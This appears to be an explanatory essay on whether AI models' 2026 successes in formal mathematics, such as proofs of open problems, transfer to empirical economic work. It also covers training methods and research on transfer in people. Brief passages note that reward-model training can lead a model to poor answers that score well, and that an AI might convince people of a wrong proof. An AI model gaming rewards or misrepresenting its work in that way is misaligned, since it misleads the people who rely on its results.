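# Do AI gains in formal reasoning carry over to real-world economic tasks?

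## Formal and empirical tasks, and what transfer would mean

Since September 2026, mathematicians and AI companies have solved hundreds of open problems using large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, computer code and mathematics. Commentators disagree about what that implies for ordinary paid work, where facts are often missing and no machine can check the answer. In late November, they were responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with its model Claude, and two independent groups confirmed it a day after he released it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The columnist Wolfgang Munchau (2026) wrote in *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job* that he worried less about the mathematicians than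 about everyone else. A columnist in Mint took the opposite view, arguing that an economy, unlike a theorem, changes while computers work on it.

A formal domain has explicit rules, and a person or program can recognise a correct answer from those rules alone. Mathematical proofs, board games and much of programming are formal. In an empirical domain, whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the text, which somebody has to observe, measure or wait for.

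### Four properties

Formal tasks differ from empirical ones mainly in four properties. They have explicit rules, meaning that someone has written down which steps are allowed. They have complete information, meaning that the problem as stated contains everything needed to solve it. They have a verifier, which is a procedure, usually a program, that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one in seconds or minutes at little expense. Finally, their target does not react, meaning that giving an answer does not change the thing the question is about.

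The table rates six tasks on these properties. Lean, in the first row, is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A wet-lab protocol is a set of instructions for an experiment with cells or chemicals. The ratings are rough, and a practitioner could disagree with several of them.

| Task | Explicit rules | Complete information | Fast, cheap check | Target does not react |
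|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
| Coding task with tests | Yes for the language, partly for the client's wishes | Mostly | Yes, for the cases the tests cover | Mostly true |
| Tax return | Largely, with room for interpretation | Only if the taxpayer's records are complete | Arithmetic at once, the rest at an audit, if one comes | Mostly true |
| Wet-lab protocol | For the steps, not for how the cells behave | No | No: days or weeks, plus materials | True of the forecast result |
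| Inflation forecast | For the price index, not for the economy | No: data arrive late, and agencies revise them | Cheap but slow | False |
| Sales negotiation | Few | No: each side hides its limit | A signature comes quickly, but nobody learns if better terms were available | False |

Only the Lean proof has all four properties, and even that requires some human judgement. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and not something weaker. Choosing which theorem to prove also happens outside Lean, and Munchau himself observes that AI has yet to ask an interesting mathematical question. Mathematics as a profession is therefore less formal than a proof.

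Programming lies between formal and empirical tasks. Programming languages have exact rules, and a computer can run a set of tests in seconds. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* ties the capability of AI systems to easily quantifiable correct answers, and treats coding as the standard example of work that has them. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A program can pass all of them and still be slow, insecure or useless to the customer, because specifications rarely include everything the customer wants. Improvement in coding is therefore evidence about paid work, since companies pay a great deal for software, but it is much weaker evidence about work without a verifier.

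Each of the other tasks lacks something different. Tax preparation has more written rules than most jobs, but a missing receipt can make a return wrong, and no amount of reasoning will reveal the error. The target of a wet-lab protocol is stable because cells do not react to a scientist's predictions, but each check takes days and costs money. A buyer in a negotiation reacts to every offer. Of the six cases, negotiation is the clearest example of a messy task, meaning one with unclear goals, missing information, changing conditions or no automatic check on the result.

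Small changes to a task can move it along the scale. A one-year inflation forecast may alter the behaviour it describes. Nowcasting inflation, which means estimating it for the present or the very recent past before the official release, is much closer to the formal end. People have already made the purchases that determine last month's price index, so the estimate cannot affect them, and the official figure is available within weeks as a check. The columnist in Mint cites a study from a Reserve Bank of India bulletin in which timely price data improved such estimates of food inflation, and machine learning improved them further.

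Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* puts whole sciences on a similar scale, from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science sits next to pure mathematics because it deals with the abstract properties of computing devices. Physics is further away because several theories can be mathematically sound, and physicists need experiments to choose between them. A single scale is convenient, but it doesn't show that a task can have some of the four properties without the others. A model that handles missing information well may still do badly against an opponent who reacts, and success at tax returns would be weak evidence of success at sales.

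### Training a language model

The check matters so much because of how developers train these models. A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model text from books, websites and code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. After trillions of such adjustments, the model can continue almost any text fluently. It has also learned many facts and some ability to reason, because both help it predict text.

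Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect worked solutions from people or another model and train the model to imitate them, using the same token-by-token method as before. This works for any task with good examples available, whether writing a sales letter or solving an integral. Its weakness is that the model is trained to match the example, so a correct solution that takes a different route counts as a deviation.

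Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without worked solutions. The model tries a problem many times, and a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. If four of sixteen attempts pass, a common version of the method raises the probability of the tokens in those four and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other twelve. If all sixteen fail, there is nothing to reinforce, so developers need problems that the model can already solve some of the time. A verifier that compares only the final number with an answer key will reward a bad argument that happens to reach the right number, while the proof checker Lean will reject it.

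For answers that no verifier can check, such as advice to a client, developers can use a reward model. People choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and the developers train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that about 88% of people will choose it. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. This extends reinforcement learning to almost any task, but the score reflects what the raters liked, and they can prefer a confident but wrong answer to an awkward but correct one. With enough training, the model may find poor answers that score well.

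A Mint article on the history of OpenAI's mathematics models shows how fast AI has improved on tasks with checkable answers. Five years ago, a model scored 55% on an exam of grade-school problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. On the hardest problems of a test drawn from high-school competitions, the company's best model scored 23% in mid-2023 and 95% by the end of 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The article attributes the rise partly to the fact that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since developers also changed the size of their models and the training data over the same years.

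In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects RLVR to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Much empirical work is testable in this sense, for example by laboratory experiment, but tests are scarcer than in mathematics. A computer can check thousands of attempted proofs in a day, whereas a one-year inflation forecast can be checked only once, after a year. Past years supply more cases, but a model's training data may already include the outcomes. What RLVR can teach therefore depends on the cost and speed of testing as well as on whether a task is testable in principle, and it can change if someone builds a cheaper test or a good simulation.

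### Three claims about carrying over

People who say that mathematical ability carries over to economic work may mean different things, and they often use evidence for one claim to support another.

The weakest claim is that the same models are good at both kinds of task. Researchers can test this by giving many models a mathematics exam and a set of practical jobs, then checking how closely the two rankings agree. If they agree closely, a company choosing a model could use the mathematics score to predict the practical one. But the agreement would not show what caused it, because a developer with more computing power, better data and more skilled engineers may well produce a model that is better at everything, even if training in mathematics contributed nothing to its practical skill.

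A stronger claim is that training on formal tasks causes gains on the others. This is transfer in the strict sense, and rankings cannot establish it. Researchers would need to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another copy for just as long on something else, then give both a test that contains no mathematics. The second copy is needed because almost any further training may raise scores a little, for instance by making the model write longer answers or follow instructions more closely. Even a clear gain would not show that the model is good at the tested task, since a model might negotiate better after training on mathematics and still negotiate poorly.

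A third claim is that formal ability is a valuable input to economic work. This could be true without any transfer, because people or other software can do the empirical part. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a commentary by a professor of mathematics, gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging. Patients used to lie still in the scanner for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s a mathematician, statisticians and an electrical engineer worked out the mathematics of compressed sensing, which lets a machine reconstruct an image from far fewer samples, and scans became much shorter. The professor thinks today's AI might have helped people invent this faster but would not have known to ask the right questions. Nobody has tested that opinion, but if it is right, the value of formal ability depends on who supplies the questions.

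Evidence for this claim has to show how the cost, speed or quality of a product changed when its makers could get mathematics done cheaply. It also matters whether mathematics was the bottleneck. If the formal part takes a tenth of the time on a project, doing it instantly shortens the project by a tenth at most. Compressed sensing avoided that limit because the new mathematics reduced how much the machine had to measure, and a study that only timed the existing steps would have missed this.

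The inference in Munchau's title, from a proof to a job, holds only if the ability behind the proof extends to the job, either because good models tend to be good at everything or because training on mathematics makes them so. The columnist in Mint rejects that inference for economic forecasting but accepts much of the claim about inputs. He grants that more computing power can help find approximate solutions to the equations that describe an economy, and that a central bank could use AI to explore how borrowers might respond if it held rates steady. The two columnists disagree more about what AI can replace than about whether it is useful.

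### Near and far transfer in people

Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century. They call it near when the two domains are closely related and far when they are only loosely related. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give algebra and geometry as an example of a near pair, and algebra and Chinese as a far one. Chess shows why the distinction between shared ability and causal transfer matters. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score half a standard deviation above non-players on tests of general cognitive ability. Chess lessons also seemed to help children, with an average gain of 0.34 standard deviations on cognitive and school tests. But only one of the studies had an active control group, in which children did another activity instead, and its effect was 0.10. The gap between players and non-players more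 likely arises because able people take up chess and do well at it. Gobet and Sala later pooled fourteen meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, covering chess, music, video games and working-memory exercises. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before correction. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often. Near transfer remained after they controlled for placebo effects. The corrected figure for chess rests on only three samples, so the evidence for chess alone is weaker than the evidence for the general pattern.

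The names of school subjects are a poor guide to how similar two tasks are. An old theory by the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth, summarised in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, is that transfer depends on how many features two domains share. For example, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them did complex sums correctly at work, but they could not solve problems of equal or lesser difficulty when these were presented abstractly, as in school. Of 471 schoolchildren without market experience, only 1% solved an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

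Some evidence points the other way. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analyse a trial in which researchers randomly assigned thirty American schools to a three-year reading programme or to a control group that received only its final year. The programme raised scores in both reading and mathematics, and the gain in mathematics was still there 14 months after the programme ended. Better reading accounted for about half of that gain. The mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems, which require reading, so this may have been fairly near transfer even though the two are separate school subjects.

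Children and language models learn too differently for these figures to serve as forecasts for AI, but the problem of distance applies to both. A test of financial work that consists largely of calculations with all the numbers supplied shares most of its steps with a mathematics exam. A model trained on mathematics could therefore improve on the test without getting better at finding a missing number or noticing that a client has given the wrong one.

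## What AI has proved in mathematics, and how it combines distant fields

People who expect AI's mathematical ability to carry over to other work usually start by citing a few results from May to November 2026. Some of these have passed mathematicians' strictest checks, while others are still supported mainly by a company's own claims. AI produced some of the results on its own and others with guidance from a professional number theorist.

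### The results of 2026

| Date | Result | Produced by | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | An internal OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians verified it, simplified it and wrote it up |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5 | An explicit example, which readers can test by algebra |
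| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | An internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | A Lean proof of each |
| September | Claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | An unreleased OpenAI model | News reports in October still treated it as OpenAI's claim |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results | The same unreleased model | Lean proofs for 127 of the problems |
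| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |

The Jacobian conjecture, in algebraic geometry, concerns polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to another point, and a determinant that measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) mention in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample and credited the discovery to work with Claude. Checking such a counterexample takes little expertise, because it only requires computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which no second map could undo.

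The August results came with more documentation, but their cost is disputed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each one resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens used to find all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the $2,000 as the price for each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success.

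The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. The main open question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI said its model had answered the question in 88 hours, Hindustan Times reported. The claim set off a quarrel between mathematicians and AI companies, which shaped how OpenAI released its October results.

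### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in discrete geometry. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026)? Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős got somewhat more from a grid and conjectured that the maximum was not much higher, at n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

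Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), the nine mathematicians who checked the model's disproof, present a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They construct sets of n points, for arbitrarily large n, in which at least n^(1+ε) pairs are exactly one unit apart, where ε is fixed and above zero. In their explicit example ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

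Erdős's own construction relies on whole numbers that are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 1,105 equals 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². On a grid, moving 4 steps across and 33 up therefore covers the same distance as moving 23 across and 24 up. Counting moves in every direction, a point well inside the grid has 32 neighbours at distance √1,105, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes the distance 1. The number 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and multiplying it by a new prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. But each new prime requires a larger grid, and the available primes get bigger, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

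The grid points can be treated as the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to a number field, a system that extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of a polynomial. This field has degree 2, and the model replaced it with a sequence of fields whose degrees grow without limit. In such fields an ordinary prime can split into many factors. In the simplified proof, 101 splits into f pairs of factors in a field of degree 2f, and each pair adds an independent choice in building steps of length one. The construction starts in a high-dimensional space and projects a bounded piece of it onto the plane. The number of points and the number of neighbours now both grow exponentially with the degree, so the number of neighbours is a fixed but very small power of the number of points.

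Two quantities could have cancelled this gain. The discriminant measures how thinly the field's integers are spread, and the class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from class field theory, a part of algebraic number theory, gives an infinite tower of fields in which both remain small enough. The steps of length one come from a counting argument that resembles earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh on class groups. Researchers had already used the same towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The model's contribution was to apply these methods to a problem about points in the plane, where most specialists were not looking for them.

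The surprising step was to let the degree of the fields grow. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people would have missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another field, keep it fixed and use more and more primes. This produces exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found it intimidating, because there are many ways to set up the construction and most of them fail.

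The nine say that the model produced its argument in one go and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition. They also found that the argument was harder than it needed to be. The model had used many primes and balanced them carefully against the discriminant, but Sawin saw after reading it that one prime was enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula predicts how many there are up to any size X. If the Riemann hypothesis, the central conjecture of number theory, is true, the error in that prediction is at most roughly the square root of X. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would be off by at most a little more than a million. Formally, the hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, have real part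 1/2.

Mathematicians proved an analogue of the hypothesis decades ago for curves over finite fields, where arithmetic wraps around as on a clock and the question is how many solutions an equation has. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of Stepanov's method, one of those used there. The method is to build a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions, so if each of N solutions is a root m times, then N × m ≤ d. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with each root repeated 50 times allows at most 20 solutions. The method is hard to use for ordinary primes because it relies on derivatives to recognise repeated roots, and whole numbers have no derivatives.

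Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a paper, and Zvi quotes it at length. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and found the right setting in which to imitate it. The ideas in the toy version came from Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, and they led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts. A theta lift converts a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. It belongs to the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that encode arithmetic. Each lift in the chain was meant to stand for one unit of multiplicity.

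Alpöge says that Claude proposed the length of the chain. To control a sum over primes up to X, it suggested √X lifts, or a thousand for primes up to a million. He expected this to astonish his colleagues, and he says that tens of other steps were comparable. As in the unit distance construction, a quantity that one might have held fixed grows with the size of the problem. There are many other ingredients, and Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions two further branches of number theory, Iwasawa theory and relative trace formulas. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge has only limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. This makes it more credible that the model supplied much of that part.

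The division of credit still rests on one person's account. That person works for the company that sells Claude, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing. The proof also had predecessors. Claude (2026), a paper of 10 August that lists the model as its author, applies Sylvester's law of inertia, a theorem from linear algebra, to the zeros of the zeta function. A person posed the problem and guided that work too. OpenAI's October release included a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and Alpöge's timeline begins that day with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". Some of the proof's approach may therefore have come from an OpenAI model.

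The proof can be checked without relying on anyone's account of where it came from. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and Maier describes the checks that volunteers ran over the next two days. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Four checking programs written independently of Lean's own accepted the exported proof, and its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Other tools confirmed that the final statement matched the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and people also read that definition themselves. Mint reports that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certificate that the two communities issued.

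A few slower checks were still running on 22 November, and no check had rejected the proof. The certified result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for the Dirichlet L-functions, one family of related functions. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved that day, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is because the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

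### How many problems the models failed to solve

OpenAI disclosed in October that it had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Dividing the 372 published families of related results by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, but that figure is only a rough guide. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can hold a main result along with consequences or alternative proofs. Some families, including the one on the zeta function, contain progress but no full solution. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved lesser problems that were not counted. The company has not said which problems the model failed to solve.

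Errors could lower the figure. OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain some, and it promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones visible. Several reports say that "many" of the proofs came with Lean versions, and Hindustan Times puts the number at 127 of the 372 problems, or about a third, at release. This share is counted by problem because several of the 722 manuscripts may belong to the same one. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs later. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians agreed that the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but had not endorsed the findings.

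Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, a Manchester mathematician who was also on the team of nine, ran a more controlled test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems associated with Erdős. He wanted problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models then tried each conjecture once, without human help, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model succeeded only if it produced a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four models settled none.

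The researchers then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it settled three more conjectures. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never settled. These figures may understate its mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe two other tests. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on every Erdős statement that volunteers had translated into Lean by then. In First Proof, thirty referees graded four AI systems' written answers to ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published.

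| Test | Problems | Settled | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 families, some with partial results | Lean for 127 problems |
| Epoch's 68 conjectures, fixed budget | 68 | 2 (3%) | Lean |
| Epoch's 68 conjectures, all attempts | 68 | 5 (7%) | Lean |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements | 9 (3%) | Lean |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 with at least one passing grade | Expert referees |

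The rates differ mainly because the problems do. The rate is 70% on a list of solved problems with short proofs and 3% on a list of the hardest open ones, so a single "success rate in mathematics" has little meaning. The models also differ, since Epoch's test used Astra and OpenAI's October results came from a model it had not released.

Most of the famous cases lack even this much context. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, the mathematician Terence Tao listed what announcements usually leave out. Companies publicise their successes but not their failures. They often withhold the number of attempts and the cost, and outsiders cannot tell how much skilled users guided the model or how much of the answer had already been published. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, adds that the unit distance result provides no information about the times when a model has claimed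 a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

For the same reasons, the cases cannot show how well a model would do on a problem someone else chose. They show that a model can sometimes solve a famous problem, which is important in itself, but a company with a particular problem needs to know how often a model succeeds.

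### Breadth, patience, repeated attempts or new ideas

Mathematicians have offered several explanations for these successes, including the models' broad knowledge and their ability to try many approaches. A firm could use broad knowledge almost anywhere, but trying many approaches helps less where checking each one is slow or expensive.

The model's breadth of knowledge explains much of the unit distance result. Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found the counterexample if they had looked for it together for about as long as they spent studying the model's answer. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group for this problem, whereas the model had the relevant number theory from the start. Breadth alone cannot be enough, however, because in Epoch's test all five models could search the same offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers, and four of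 them settled none of the problems. Adding that library had also made no difference to accuracy on another set of open conjectures.

Bloom also credits the model's patience. He thinks that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering on paths that a person would dismiss. To find the unit distance counterexample, a mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, consider other number fields worth a long exploration, and know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems would complete the argument. Few people met all these conditions, but the model did. Arul Shankar read the record of the model's reasoning and found that most of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample, which supports Bloom's explanation.

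The later results fit this account only in part. Astra disproved two of the five Erdős conjectures it settled, including one that Erdős had worked on since 1931, and people may have neglected to look for such disproofs. The other three were true, so looking for a counterexample would not have helped. Not every solution took much perseverance, either. Astra refuted one conjecture in all six attempts, once in five hours for $47. In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the direction and supplied some of the persistence over those six weeks.

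Another possibility is that companies make very many attempts and publish only the lucky ones. OpenAI denies this for its October release. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose such details.

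Epoch's repeated runs are better evidence, though the results are mixed. Astra settled two of the conjectures every time it tried, which is unlikely to be luck. It settled two others in only one of three attempts, so repeated attempts also help. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides a further test, using a system that organises many copies of a model. It reports that the system, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, reached the central design of the unit distance solution over 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward each time. If that is right, organised search can bring a second model to the same idea. But the developers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they already knew that a model could find a solution.

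There is also some luck in the choice of problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of open problems and keeping the ones they solve. A mathematician picks a few questions and works on them for years. Trying 4,000 problems once each will find the ones that happen to be easy for a machine, even if it solves few of the ones people most wanted answered.

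It is hardest to settle whether the models have new ideas, because mathematicians disagree about what counts as one. W. T. Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the hints would include looking for a counterexample and trying fields of increasing degree, and he thinks the series would be fairly short. He first believed that the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought would have required a major new idea, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. Shankar read the same argument and concluded that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change in existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from an old one in a new form.

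Breadth and patience are enough to explain the unit distance result. The Riemann proof is harder to explain that way. Tao had said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and according to Alpöge, the chain of √X lifts has no obvious model in earlier work. The Riemann proof also involved the most guidance from a specialist and is the least understood of the results. Until others can follow the argument, they cannot say how much of it is new.

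### Solutions that people cannot yet explain

Mathematicians' main objection to these results concerns understanding. After the Navier–Stokes claim, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies' use of open problems to test their models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed the letter by early October. On 2 June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, quotes the declaration's suggestion that protecting the field's values may be worth a delay in obtaining results. He replies that delay may not be the only drawback,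 since some theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to follow.

The two proofs discussed above differ widely in how well mathematicians understand them. The nine mathematicians reduced the unit distance argument to a few pages that a graduate student in number theory could read. Bloom thinks it taught them a moderate amount about geometry, by showing that number theory bears on such questions more than people had suspected. He adds that a proof of the conjecture would probably have brought new geometric tools, but the counterexample brought none. The Riemann proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Two days after its release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already published a draft explaining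 its methods.

How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they need only a certificate that it is true. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Hector Pasten on a larger benefit, a complete dictionary between branches of mathematics that so far have only partial connections. He said this would require a proof that is understood as well as correct.

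In nearly all the 2026 cases, the question also came from people or existing lists. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Litt, who says that in his own research, finding the right lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it.

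## Arguments for and against transfer

The 2026 proofs are evidence about AI's ability in mathematics. Drawing conclusions from them about other work requires further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### Reasoning as one skill

The simplest argument for transfer is that writing a long proof takes skills that lawyers, engineers and doctors also need, such as keeping hundreds of steps consistent, noticing mistakes and abandoning an approach that isn't working. If a model has become much better at these things in mathematics, it should therefore have become better at law, engineering and medicine too. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it announced the unit distance result in May, saying that the abilities to keep a complicated argument coherent and to connect distant areas of knowledge are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering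 and medicine.

In 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. It gave no answer to the sixth, where earlier models would often have invented one. Alexander Wei, who led the work, says in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that knowing what one doesn't know is not specific to mathematics, and that he would like models to admit ignorance on everyday questions too.

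The weakness in the argument for transfer is that real-world tasks depend on more than the reasoning they share with formal problems. Suppose a report to a client is useful only if its reasoning is sound and its facts are right, and that these are independent. If the reasoning is sound 80% of the time and the facts are right 60% of the time, 48% of the reports are useful. Perfect reasoning would raise that only to 60%. The reasoning skill itself may also be less general than it seems. A model that finds the invalid step in a proof could still overlook a contradiction between two witnesses, and only experiments can show whether training on proofs helps it catch such contradictions.

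### General-purpose methods

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 math olympiad, and both presented it as more than a mathematical success. Wei's announcement of OpenAI's result, reproduced by Willison, credits "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" rather than a method built for one task. Scaling up test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers, let OpenAI's model work on the problems for hours.

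In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei's colleague Noam Brown contrasts the approach with his earlier work on AI for poker and with a system for the board game Diplomacy, which Wei had also worked on. Those projects took years, and Brown no longer thought it worthwhile to spend that long on a system that could do only one thing. The team also chose not to use Lean because, Wei said, people can approach much more of the world with informal reasoning than they can formalise. He was encouraged early on by progress on tasks that are hard to verify. The olympiad proofs were also hard to verify, and three former medallists had to grade each one.

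Google's system had changed in the same direction. In 2024, experts had to translate the olympiad problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, worked from the official wording and finished within the contest's time limit. But Google had also trained this version on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions and added hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh later said that a system without the olympiad material could reach the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. He did not say that this system had also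 been trained without the theorem-proving data.

The argument from these statements is that the methods are not specific to mathematics, so they should also produce gains in other fields. However, "general-purpose" can mean that developers could reuse the method on legal work, provided they collect legal tasks and find a way to grade the answers. It can also mean that a model trained on mathematics becomes better at legal work without that effort, and only this is transfer. The researchers mostly claim that the method can be reused. Wei told Scientific American that the team used general methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math", and his colleague Sheryl Hsu said that OpenAI was now applying them elsewhere.

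Outsiders could not check even the first claim at the time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had not described its model's training data and that DeepMind had not said whether its approach could handle other scientific fields. Google's next gold medal, two months later, was in a university programming contest, which is also a formal domain. Breuer (2025) nevertheless presented it on Google's blog as a sign of ability in "abstract problem solving". The researchers' forecasts were also unreliable. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Wei called the Millennium Prize problems "still very far away" about sixteen months before the Riemann proof. If the researchers underestimated their own methods in mathematics, their hopes for other fields are weak evidence for or against transfer.

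### Anything with a test

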